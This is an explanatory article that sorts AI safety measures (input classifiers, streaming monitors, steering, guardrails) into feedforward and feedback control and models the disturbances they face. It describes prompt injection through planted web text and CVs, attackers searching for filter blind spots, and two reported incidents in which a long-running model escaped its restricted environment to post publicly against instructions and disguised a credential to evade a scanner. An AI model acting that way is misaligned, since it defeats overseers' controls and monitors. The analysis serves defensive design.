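# Feedforward and Feedback Placement of Safety Measures in AI Generation Pipelines

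## What feedforward and feedback mean in a generation pipeline

A generation pipeline is the series of steps by which a generative AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns a request into text or into an action in other software. Companies that run these models place safety measures at several points in the pipeline. Some measures screen the request before the model answers, while others monitor the answer as it forms or check the finished text. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes within bounds, describes this choice with the terms feedforward and feedback. Feedforward means acting before the result exists, using what is known to predict the action's effect, while feedback means acting on a measurement of what the system has produced.

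### A heater and two thermometers

The control engineer Guzmán describes feedforward as measuring a disturbance and feeding it forward into the loop before it affects the output. For example, a controller that tries to keep a house at 21 °C might turn up the heating whenever a thermometer on an outside wall shows a drop in temperature. The heating increases before the room has cooled, but this works only if the builder knows roughly how much heat the house loses for each degree of cold and the thermometer measures whatever is cooling the house. If somebody opens a window, the room gets cold but the outdoor reading doesn't change, so the controller doesn't respond. Other examples of disturbances are road slopes for a car's speed control and changing sunlight for a solar power plant.

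A thermostat in the living room uses feedback. It turns up the heat when the room falls below 21 °C, whatever the reason, so nobody has to foresee an open window. But it responds late, because the room must cool before the thermostat can detect a change, and the radiators then take some minutes to warm up. Engineers call this kind of delay dead time. For a safety measure, it is the delay between a harmful event and the first moment at which an intervention can take effect. Many systems use both methods, with feedforward making most of the correction and feedback correcting the remaining error.

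A boiler on a timer measures nothing and heats the house at six o'clock in any weather. Some textbooks call this feedforward, while others call it open-loop control and keep "feedforward" for controllers that measure a disturbance. In an AI system, a fixed safety instruction resembles the timer, and a filter on incoming requests resembles a controller that measures the outdoor temperature. Both rely on a prediction that somebody made before the reply existed, so both belong on the feedforward side.

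### The pipeline in order

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a tutorial from Stanford's aerospace department, traces an exchange through a language model. A user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, and the model replies that it can do that and asks whether the user prefers morning or afternoon.

When a request arrives, an input classifier, a model that scores requests for harm, can reject it before the main model answers. A classifier's performance is measured by its miss rate (the share of harmful cases it fails to catch) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags). Next, the surrounding software adds material such as the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps outside documents like an airline's fare page. An attacker may have planted instructions in that page for the model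 to send the traveller's card number to a stranger.

The model splits all this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one large array of numbers, the activations, into another. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations, and activation steering changes them at run time to alter the model's behaviour. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token, and a decoding procedure picks one, usually with some randomness. The new token is added to the text and the stack runs again, so each token is conditioned on all the earlier ones. This is called autoregressive decoding. The question about morning or afternoon takes eleven passes. The part of a response generated so far is its prefix, and a streaming monitor is a classifier that scores the prefix repeatedly as the response grows.

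The system then shows the text to a reader or carries out an action, such as sending a booking to an airline. Exposure is the harmful text a reader has seen, or the action the system has carried out, before an intervention takes effect. If a monitor scores the output so far every 50 tokens while the text streams to the reader, a harmful passage that begins just after one check can run for almost 50 tokens before the next. Days or weeks later, staff or other models may review the logs, and their findings shape new instructions, filters and training runs.

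In control terms, the plant (the system being controlled) is the model together with its decoding procedure. Its state is everything about the past that affects what comes next. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) takes the state to be the whole sequence of tokens so far. A sensor measures some quantity relevant to safety, and an actuator changes the output in response. In an output filter, the sensor is a classifier and the actuator is a switch that withholds text. A disturbance is anything that pushes the output towards harm, such as a harmful request, the planted text on the fare page, or an unlucky sample from the decoder. The term fits user requests badly because, unlike cold weather for a heating system, a request is also the job to be done, so a filter that rejects it also prevents the job from being done.

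### One question for sorting measures

A safety measure is feedback if its action depends on anything the current response has produced, and feedforward otherwise. System prompts and input classifiers are feedforward. A streaming monitor is feedback because its verdict changes with the text generated so far.

A safety measure is feedback if what it does depends on the text the model has generated, and feedforward if it does not, regardless of when it acts. Adding the same vector to a model's activations at every token is therefore feedforward. It continues throughout the response, but the vector stays the same whatever the model writes. Grammar-constrained decoding, which permits only tokens that keep the text in a valid format, is feedback because the permitted tokens depend on the text generated so far, even though the grammar is set in advance. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) make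 a similar distinction in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* when they call prompting a form of pre-decoding control, since it shapes the probabilities before the first token and does not intervene afterwards.

The word "produced" in the question is ambiguous before the first token appears, when the model has computed activations but written no text. Amo Alonso and Pavone count any correction that depends on the current activation as feedback, even at that point. Someone concerned with the text would call a probe on the request's activations feedforward, since it can trigger a refusal before the model writes anything. Both descriptions are correct because they refer to different loops, one through the activations and one through the text.

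### The answer changes with the loop

Safety training is the clearest case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its learned parameters, towards the answers people prefer. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. That description is correct over months, but the weights are fixed before any one reply begins, and nothing in the reply can change them. Amo Alonso and Pavone's framework covers both timescales by treating weight updates and run-time corrections as feedback on different states, of which the weights change most slowly. Trained models often behave well in contexts nobody foresaw, but training alone cannot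 certify that they will, because the weights contain no check on the particular reply.

Standing instructions are themselves revised through a slow feedback loop. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article for software developers, recommends that people improve the instructions and checks around a coding agent whenever a fault recurs. Each instruction is then feedforward for the next task and a product of feedback from earlier ones.

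In a conversation, feedback can also act between turns, at an intermediate speed. On turn two, an input filter may read the new message together with the model's first reply. The filter is feedforward with respect to the second reply, which does not exist yet, but it is feedback with respect to the conversation because it reacts to the first reply.

A filter on the finished reply counts as feedback because it acts on what the model wrote. But a filter that only blocks does not close a loop, because it measures the output without correcting it, just as a fuse cuts a current without regulating it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places such a guard on AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. The pipeline holds the draft of the final reply while a judging model determines whether to release or replace it. The paper calls this an online feedback loop, but that overstates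 what the guard does, because the verdict controls only what is delivered and gives the agent no information it could use to correct itself.

Other designs do send the measurement back:

- In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guard model comments on an agent's plan, and the agent revises the plan before any tool runs. The extra model calls add delay.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) makes the correction in mid-response. The model discards only the problematic segment and continues from a safe point.

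A single risk assessment can be used both to block an action and to give the agent feedback. In an example from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent is allowed to publish an aggregate report without personal identifiers, but it proposes to publish an unredacted draft. The guardrail sends its risk assessment to a gate, which can stop the publication. The agent also receives advice to remove the identifiers first. In one experimental condition, the researchers withhold this advice, so the agent isn't told what to fix. As the paper's title indicates, giving an agent feedback does not guarantee that it will be safer.

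Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, object to blocking because refusal is itself an action. An agent that refuses to steer a fast car as it nears an obstacle can cause the crash. They borrow the safety filter from control theory, which has three parts: a monitor that scores each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and a rule for switching between the two. They write that existing guardrails for language models typically provide only the monitor. This objection matters most for agents that drive or spend money. Blocking is enough when somebody asks a chatbot for bomb instructions, because giving no answer is a good outcome.

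Their own guardrail is feedback on the text, because it reads an action that the agent has already written. It is also feedforward with respect to the world, because it predicts what that action would do to the car or the bank balance and intervenes before any of it happens.

### Four nested axes

Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish loops more precisely than by calling them "fast" or "slow". They treat a generative model as nested dynamical systems, each with a state and a transition map, which is the rule that advances the state by one step. These steps run along four axes.

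| Axis | State | Rule for one step | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Vector for each position, $x_t$ | $y_t=\sum_{\tau\le t}\alpha_{t\tau}v_\tau$ | One position draws on the words before it |
| Depth | Activations, $h_\ell$ | $h_\ell=\mathcal{B}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ | The text so far passes through one layer |
| Generation | Text so far, $s_k$ | $s_{k+1}=\phi(s_k,F(s_k))$ | The reply grows by one token |
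| Interaction | Context, $c_n$ | $c_{n+1}=\psi(c_n,a_n)$ | The user answers "morning" |

On the token axis, $v_\tau$ is the content at an earlier position $\tau$, and $\alpha_{t\tau}$ is the weight of that content at position $t$. $\mathcal{B}_\ell$ is one layer, $F$ is the whole stack of layers, and $\phi$ is the decoding rule. On the interaction axis, $a_n$ is a complete reply, and $\psi$ is the outside world, which receives the reply and returns something new. Each step along an axis requires every axis inside it to run to completion. One more exchange requires a whole reply, one more token requires a pass through all the layers, and one layer requires mixing all the positions. Training is the slowest loop and lies outside all four axes.

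Control enters as an extra term. On the depth axis a controller adds a correction $u_\ell(h_\ell)$ to the activations between layers; on the generation axis it adjusts the decoding rule, giving $s_{k+1}=\phi(s_k,F(s_k),u_k)$. If $u$ depends on the current state, the law is feedback. If it is a constant, it is not. (The authors also class ordinary autoregressive decoding as open-loop, a claim that depends on how errors grow over a response.)

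The axes differ in what a controller can observe and change. Along the token and depth axes, an engineer with access to the model can read the state and write to it directly. Along the interaction axis, a controller can observe only the model's replies and act only by adding to the context, without knowing how the world will respond. Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that a control at this outer level should be the last line of defence, because the inner loops have already finished by the time it acts. Their argument is based on the structure of the system and doesn't account for the accuracy of the inner sensors. A poor probe deep in the model may well be less effective than a strong classifier on the text.

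### Where the control view comes from

The idea of feedback predates AI as a discipline. Nosrati and colleagues trace it to Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics in 1948 on the principle that systems regulate themselves through feedback. Reinforcement learning later grew partly out of optimal control, and RLHF added an explicit feedback loop to language model training in 2022.

Researchers began treating the language model itself as the controlled system in 2023. In May of that year, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) gave, in *Taming AI Bots*, what was to their knowledge the first formal account of controllability for such models, meaning which states an input can drive them to. They modelled the language model as a discrete-time stochastic system and argued that a well-trained one can reach any meaning with some probability, however small, so an attacker can steer it. They added that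 a designer can build the sampling process to turn away from undesirable regions before the text enters them, and they called for safeguards at both input and output.

Bhargava and colleagues followed in October with experiments that treated the prompt as the control input. Using Falcon and Llama models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, they took passages from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts that would force a chosen next token. With ten tokens or fewer, they could make the passage's actual next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. They could do the same for any of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Four-token prompts made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. These models are small by today's standards, and forcing one token is very different from forcing a page of harmful text. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who chooses the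 prompt may be able to produce outputs that are improbable under ordinary prompts.

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) looked beyond the single output and argued that safety depends on the feedback loop between a model and its user. In their example, a chatbot tells a child to take a bowl for heating food. The advice is harmless until the child microwaves a metal one, so the safe reply specifies a suitable bowl at the start. Pandya and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, later trained a working version of this idea and tested it in simulated driving, driver assistance and online shopping. By 2026 the terms "feedforward" and "feedback" had reached working programmers. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* sorts the aids around a coding agent into guides (feedforward) and sensors (feedback). It warns that sensors alone give "an agent that keeps repeating the same mistakes",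 while guides alone give one whose rules nobody tests.

### What a sceptic can fairly object

A thermostat has a target temperature, but a good reply has no equivalent number, so the usual approach is to set a boundary instead. Ramnauth and colleagues define a safe set, the states that a given specification accepts, and require a system that starts inside the set to stay there. Bajcsy and Fisac likewise separate what people value, which a system should pursue, from what they need, which it must never violate. Pandya and colleagues also measure the distance to the boundary. For a shopping agent, this is how far the user's bank balance is above the monthly cost of living. This works well for money or distance on a road, but for hurtful or dangerous text the measure is usually just a classifier's score, including the classifier's errors. Ramnauth and colleagues concede that their framework can't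 give absolute guarantees because social norms are hard to specify.

Much of classical control also assumes that a linear model describes the plant reasonably well. Bhargava and colleagues list three departures from the classical picture: text comes in discrete tokens, the state grows with every token, and the controller and the model take turns adding to the state, whereas a normal control input acts while the plant is also changing on its own. Amo Alonso and Pavone admit that classical control was not built for language models, but reply that engineers never fully characterised a jet engine either; they measured a few relevant quantities and corrected those. This is a fair defence of feedback but a much weaker one of feedforward, which depends on predicting what a disturbance will do, so any error in the prediction leads to an error in the correction.

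The most serious objection is that people who attack language models deliberately search for a controller's blind spots, unlike a physical disturbance such as wind. Control theory can model such attackers with dynamic games, in which the designer assumes that an opponent will do the most harm the rules allow. Bajcsy and Fisac build their proposal on these games, but they also report the known drawback that pessimistic assumptions tend to make a system over-cautious even with ordinary users. In aircraft collision avoidance, limits on thrust and angle of attack restrict what the other aircraft can do, but no comparable limits apply to what a person can type.

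So the theorems carry over only in part, and Amo Alonso and Pavone call their own framework "far from being a finished theory". The distinction between acting on a prediction and acting on a measurement holds despite all three objections, because it depends only on what information existed when the measure acted. The table below applies this distinction to common measures. The third column describes the loop within a single reply, and the fourth gives a slower loop where one exists.

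| Measure | When it acts | Loop within one reply | Slower loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Before the request arrives | Feedforward | Feedback from rated answers to weights |
| System prompt | Before generation | Feedforward, with no measurement | Feedback when operators revise it |
| Input classifier | Before generation | Feedforward from the request | Feedback across turns, if it reads earlier replies |
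| Screening of fetched documents | Before generation | Feedforward from the documents | Feedback across an agent's steps |
| Probe on the request's activations | Before the first token | Feedforward for the text | None by itself |
| Steering by a constant push | During generation | Feedforward | Feedback when engineers retune it |
| Steering by a measured activation | During generation | Feedback on the depth axis; corrects | None by itself |
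| Grammar-constrained decoding | During generation | Feedback from the prefix; corrects by excluding tokens | None by itself |
| Streaming monitor that stops the response | During generation | Feedback; stops without correcting | Feedback if the next turn takes account of the stop |
| Backtracking, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* | During generation | Feedback; corrects | Feedback during training |
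| Filter on the finished reply, as in *AgentDoG 1.5* | Before display | Feedback; blocks or replaces | Feedback through logs |
| Plan revision, as in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | Before a tool runs | Feedback; corrects | Feedback across an agent's steps |
| Review of logs | After display or action | None; too late for this reply | Feedback to instructions, filters and training |

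## Listing the disturbances and deciding which can be predicted

A disturbance model lists everything that can push an AI product's output towards harm, with a few facts about each source. The designer needs this list before choosing among prompts, filters and monitors because each works against only some sources, just as a heating system's outdoor thermometer can't detect an open window.

To write one, the designer follows the data through the pipeline and notes every point where something uncontrolled comes in, such as the user's message, a fetched web page, the random draw at each token or the model's own earlier text. Each source has a row, and each row answers four questions:

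1. When does the disturbance enter? A request arrives before generation, while an unlucky token arrives during it.
2. Is it visible before generation?
3. Is it random or adversarial? Random disturbances pay no attention to the defence, whereas an adversary looks for a way past it.
4. Is the effect reversible? A flight assistant can release a seat it has put on hold, but nobody can recall a card number from a stranger.

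Feedforward requires the disturbance to be visible. It also requires at least a crude model of how the output responds to both the disturbance and the correction, according to *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of chemical engineering lecture slides. A pipeline may lack such a model even when the request is visible.

### Requests: open, ambiguous and disguised

An openly harmful request meets both conditions, because all the evidence is in the message and anyone can predict what a compliant answer would contain. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature sets how much randomness the decoder uses). Another model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. Decisions were slightly more consistent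 for prompts containing words like "bomb" or "hack" (correlation 0.18). All 15 prompts about self-harm were stable, meaning that at least 16 of the 20 answers had the same verdict.

Requests for copyrighted text were far less consistent, and 89% of the 112 in the set were unstable. Larsen suggests that the models were unsure whether reproducing such text is harmful. He sorted the prompts into categories by keyword, so the percentages are rough. The copyright requests were just as visible as the self-harm ones, but they were hard because there was no clear rule about what should follow.

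Dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, are harder still. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes the problem in cybersecurity, where restrictions on harmful uses can also slow defensive work, such as building agents that find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Whether an answer does harm depends on the user's intent, which the message may not reveal. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help much, because its input would be the same message.

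More context sometimes helps, because it gives the sensor more to measure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the chatbot to interpret a request in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. For risks that emerge across separate conversations, a second model writes short factual notes, which the company keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

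A disguised request is visible as text, but its meaning is hidden. Users can get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the same international report. A rephrased request still contains its whole purpose in one message. A split request spreads its purpose across several messages, so a filter that reads one message at a time won't find that purpose.

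### Text planted in documents

Planted text works because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. He doubts anyone will ever fully solve the problem, because the model only predicts the next token from everything it has been given.

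Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common planted instructions are on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrases, checked the matches, and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Searches through two other services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, where software can read them but people don't see them. The researchers then gave pages with planted instructions to 13 models. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the pages as plain text. Keeping the page's structure reduced compliance to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

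Many of these instructions are closer to a "keep out" sign than to an attack. In the main crawl, site operators wrote about four-fifths of them, and the most common template is an instruction for visiting AIs to return random numbers. Only around 1,500 of the total were attempts to manipulate someone's reputation.

Planted text that follows familiar patterns seems easy to predict, because it arrives before the model reads it and 54 templates account for 95% of the cases. But a search for known phrases finds mostly familiar attacks, so these figures are little help in predicting text written to avoid detection. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google also reports a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, so a designer who filled in this row a year ago should check it again.

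### Disturbances from inside the system

Sampling randomness enters at every token, and the request can't be used to predict a particular draw. Across all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of Larsen's prompts produced more than one verdict, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where the decoder always picks the most likely token, the verdicts for 5% to 12% of prompts changed with the seed, partly because of hardware rounding and inconsistency in the judging model. Lower temperatures made decisions more consistent, but not safer on average. The models complied least at the highest temperature, perhaps because their answers became less coherent. These models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

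What a designer can predict is the rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one such answer among $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of causing at least one, but a test of 1,000 queries would probably show none. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's probability of failure and extrapolate from the ten highest, which grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are accurate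 enough to decide whether a product needs a monitor, but they can't be used to identify which answer the monitor will have to stop.

The model's own mistakes are harder to forecast, because they can occur when the user, the documents and the draw are all ordinary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that behaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. Staff told it to post some results only to the company's Slack workspace. The model instead spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted them publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions called for. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

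Drift is a gradual change in a model's behaviour over a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies three common origins: a single deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave, slow escalation by the user, and conversation content that causes drift without anyone intending it. The paper presents unintended drift as the most concerning kind because it exposes people to unsafe replies they never sought.

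Drift can level off as a conversation continues. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's token probabilities moved from those of a stronger reference model reading the same conversation. It fitted the change from one turn to the next as $\Delta D_t=a+bD_t$, where $D_t$ is the distance at turn $t$. A negative $b$ means that large deviations tend to shrink, and the distance settles around $-a/b$. For one model with 8 billion parameters, this level was 20.4, and reminders of the user's goal lowered it to 17.6. The conversations were short, and the study measured loss of the user's goal rather than loss of safety, so it offers only indirect evidence about harmful drift. Drift also leaves evidence in the transcript, which matters for placement because a filter that reads the whole transcript after turn 20 can act on that evidence before reply 21.

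The resulting disturbance model looks like this for a general assistant that can also book flights:

| Source | When it enters | Visible before generation? | Random or adversarial? | Effect reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | With the request | Yes, and its effect is clear | Deliberate, though often with no attempt to evade | No, once a reader has the text |
| Ambiguous dual-use request | With the request | The text is, but the purpose often isn't | Mostly innocent, with some hostile users | No for text; a wrong refusal is easier to put right |
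| Disguised request | With one request or in pieces over several | The text is, but the meaning isn't | Adversarial | No, once a reader has the text |
| Text planted in a document | When the software fetches the document | Yes, if something screens the raw document | Adversarial, or a site owner's general defence | A held seat, yes; a sent card number, no |
| Sampling randomness | At every token | Only the overall rate | Random, unless a user keeps resending | Only before the text is on screen |
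| The model's own mistakes | During generation and between actions | No | Neither label fits well, since a model may work around a check | A private draft, yes; a public post, often no |
| Drift | Over many turns | Yes for the next reply, from the transcript | Either | Reminders help later replies only |

Whether the harm from a disturbance can be undone depends on the product as well as the source. A planted sentence matters much more in an assistant that can spend money than in one that only summarises pages. A designer should also expect the list of disturbances to be incomplete, because OpenAI's tests missed failures that appeared in use. Anything missing from the list counts as an unseen disturbance.

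### What each kind of control leaves behind

A simple linear system shows why this matters for the choice of measure. Let $d$ be the size of a disturbance, $u$ the correction, and $y$ the distance of the output from where it should be. The plant turns the correction into an effect $Gu$, while the disturbance has the effect $G_d d$, so

$$y=Gu+G_d d.$$

A feedforward controller measures $d$ and applies $u=-Fd$, where $F$ is its rule for converting a measurement into a correction. Substituting this gives

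$$y=(G_d-GF)\,d.$$

The error disappears if $F=G_d/G$, which requires the designer to know both effects exactly. A feedback controller measures $y$ instead and applies $u=-Cy$. Then $y=G_d d-GCy$, and collecting the terms in $y$ gives

$$y=\frac{G_d\,d}{1+GC}.$$

The product $GC$ is the loop gain, which is how strongly the system counteracts an error. The derivation doesn't require measuring $d$ or knowing its source.

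Suppose $G_d=1$ and $G=1$. A feedforward rule that is 10% too weak has $F=0.9$ and leaves $1-0.9=0.1$ of a disturbance it can detect. It applies no correction to a disturbance it can't detect, so all of that disturbance remains. Feedback alone, with a loop gain of 9, leaves $1/(1+9)=0.1$ of a disturbance whether or not the feedforward rule can detect it. With both controllers, feedback acts on what feedforward leaves, so a detected disturbance shrinks to $0.1/10=0.01$ of its original size.

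| Control | Share left of a seen disturbance | Share left of an unseen disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Feedforward, 10% wrong | 0.1 | 1 |
| Feedback, loop gain 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The feedback figures apply only after the loop has had time to respond. During the dead time the whole disturbance reaches the output, so the reversibility column matters. A later correction can warm a cold room but can't retrieve a disclosed card number. Delay also limits how high the loop gain can safely go. In a control course at Sweden's KTH, Johansson notes that feedback amplifies disturbances at any frequency where the factor $1/(1+GC)$ has a magnitude greater than 1.

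Feedforward can also make matters worse. Faanes and Skogestad, in *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty*, show that the fraction of a disturbance's effect left by an otherwise ideal feedforward controller equals the relative error in its model of the plant and the disturbance. In their example, the correction is 33% stronger than the designer assumed and the disturbance 33% weaker. For an expected disturbance of 1, the controller subtracts 1.33 from an actual disturbance of 0.67 and leaves $-0.66$, an error about as large as with no control but in the opposite direction. A larger modelling error would make the result worse than no control. Similarly, a filter that refuses a nurse's question about overdoses corrects for a danger that wasn't there and leaves the nurse without a needed answer.

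A safety filter with a 10% miss rate stops nine out of ten harmful requests completely and lets the tenth through at full strength, whereas a heating controller that removes nine-tenths of the cold leaves the room slightly cool. For safety filters, the combined-control figure of 0.01 therefore means that one harmful case in a hundred gets through. This holds only if the second measure catches as large a share of the first one's misses as it would of harmful cases in general. If both filters tend to miss the same cases, more than one in a hundred will get through.

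### When the source adapts to the defence

If a disturbance is random, its average is a sensible measure of risk. Let $p(d)$ be how often disturbance $d$ occurs and $m(d)$ the chance that the filter misses it. The share of harmful cases that get through is

$$\sum_d p(d)\,m(d).$$

An attacker searches for the $d$ with the highest $m(d)$ instead of drawing from $p(d)$, so the relevant quantity moves towards $\max_d m(d)$ as he makes more attempts. Suppose a filter misses 1% of phrasings of some harmful request. Somebody who tries 300 unrelated phrasings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. He can then reuse it and share it, which changes the mix of requests, and the same filter misses close to 100% of those later requests.

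*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats robustness as dependent on the attacker's budget. Attackers need only one successful technique, while defenders must cover many. The survey distinguishes held-out attacks from adaptive attacks, which a designer might confuse. Held-out attacks, which the defence's developers did not use, show whether the defence generalises to a stated range of attacks. Adaptive attacks show what happens once the attacker has taken the defence into account. A good result on held-out attacks doesn't guarantee one on adaptive attacks, and the survey concludes that current techniques may offer "bounded rather than absolute robustness" against strong attackers.

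Average scores can mislead even before anyone adapts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests ten guard models and reports a gap of 57.2 percentage points between performance on public benchmark prompts and on new ones. The study suggests that the benchmark scores may reflect overfitting or benchmark prompts in the training data.

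Asking whether the disturbance would change if the defence did helps answer the third question of the disturbance model. Sampling noise would not change, but a user who can resend a request freely can exploit it, because each attempt draws a new sample. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover attackers who send many queries without learning from their failures, so they are a reasonable guide to careless misuse but may well understate determined misuse.

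The model's own mistakes sometimes change in response to the defence as well. In another case that OpenAI describes, with no outside attacker involved, a scanner blocked the long-running model's attempt to use a credential. The model then disguised the credential, and wrote in its reasoning that it did so to keep the scanner from recognising it. One company's account of one model doesn't show how common this is, but it is enough to make it unsafe to treat such mistakes as purely random in agents that run for hours. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step could look acceptable by itself.

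David C warns against relying on filters that look for known bad phrases to stop planted text, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. He would rather use conventional software rules to limit what the system can do, so that a successful attack achieves less. He adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task. He also notes that an attacker will probably need several tries, so defenders may detect him from failed tool calls in the logs before he succeeds. This is feedback across attempts, and it can work even if no filter would have recognised any one of them.

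### What survives without linearity

The need to measure the output does not depend on the linear equations, so it still holds for language models, which are not linear. If two cases look identical before generation and only one will go wrong, a feedforward measure must either block both or pass both. When the failure comes from an unlucky sample, the cases first differ in the generated text, so a measure has to read that text to tell them apart.

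Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a more general result that also covers nonlinear systems. They measure uncertainty about a system's state as entropy, in bits, and show that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\le\Delta H_{\text{open}}+I(X;C).$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most uncertainty a controller can remove without observing the system, $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is what it can remove with observation, and $I(X;C)$ is the information it gains about the state $X$. Their simplest example is a system that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a controller that can either flip the value or leave it alone. Without observing the value, the controller can't make the result any more certain. If it observes the value first, it can produce a 0 every time, so one bit of measurement removes one bit of uncertainty.

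The theorem sets only an upper limit, so a particular monitor may achieve less. It also concerns uncertainty rather than harm, and a perfectly predictable reply can still be dangerous. Touchette and Lloyd note an exception: a controller needs no measurement if its action forces every starting state to the same result. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request is safe from unseen disturbances, but one that must also answer harmless requests needs measurement.

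The exact gains don't carry over to language models. $G$ can't be given as one number, because the same instruction may change one reply completely and another not at all. A filter's measured miss rate likewise depends on the mix of requests in the test, so multiplying two such rates gives at best a rough estimate.

A designer can't estimate the risk of a conversation by scoring its messages separately and adding the scores, because a harmful request can be split into steps that are harmless individually but dangerous together. In a linear system, by contrast, the combined effect of two disturbances is the sum of their separate effects, so an engineer can study them one at a time.

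## Estimating how errors grow as a response gets longer

In autoregressive decoding, later tokens build on earlier ones, so one mistake can lead to more. A designer who knows how quickly mistakes build up can estimate how much a model may write before something should check it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a well-known argument that they build up very quickly. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the response outside the set of correct answers, and nothing later brings it back. The probability that a response of $n$ tokens is correct is then

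$$(1-e)^n.$$

For $e=0.001$, this gives about a 90% chance of a correct response at 100 tokens, 37% at 1,000 and 0.005% at 10,000. A more accurate model only delays the decline, and would need an $e$ of about 0.00001 to have a 90% chance at 10,000 tokens.

LeCun accepts that training, including RLHF, can lower $e$, but he wrote that it "cannot eliminate the problem entirely", according to *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese web page that reproduces his posts. He also applies the argument to safety, saying at a New York University seminar in September 2025 that large language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports.

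Nobody disputes the algebra. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists what it takes for granted: $e$ is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a response that has gone wrong never recovers. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

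### When errors cluster

Suppose the model never makes errors on 90% of requests but has an error rate of 0.01 per token on the other 10%. The average is still 0.001, but at 1,000 tokens about 90% of responses are correct instead of 37%, because nearly all the errors fall in the harder 10%. Larsen's refusal tests suggest that safety errors cluster in the same way, since verdicts were much steadier for some kinds of harmful request than for others. A designer therefore can't work out what share of responses will fail from an average error rate per token.

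Errors may also cluster within a response. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the many that grammar and nearby words largely determine. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they estimate

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

By one measurement, about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If a 1,000-token response has 90 such key tokens with an error rate of 0.01, and the rest have an error rate of 0.0001, the formula gives a 37% chance that the response is correct, the same as LeCun's. Separating the key tokens from the rest makes no difference by itself, because the average error rate is still about 0.001. The estimate improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the response. If it stopped at 20, for instance,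 the chance of a correct response would be 74%.

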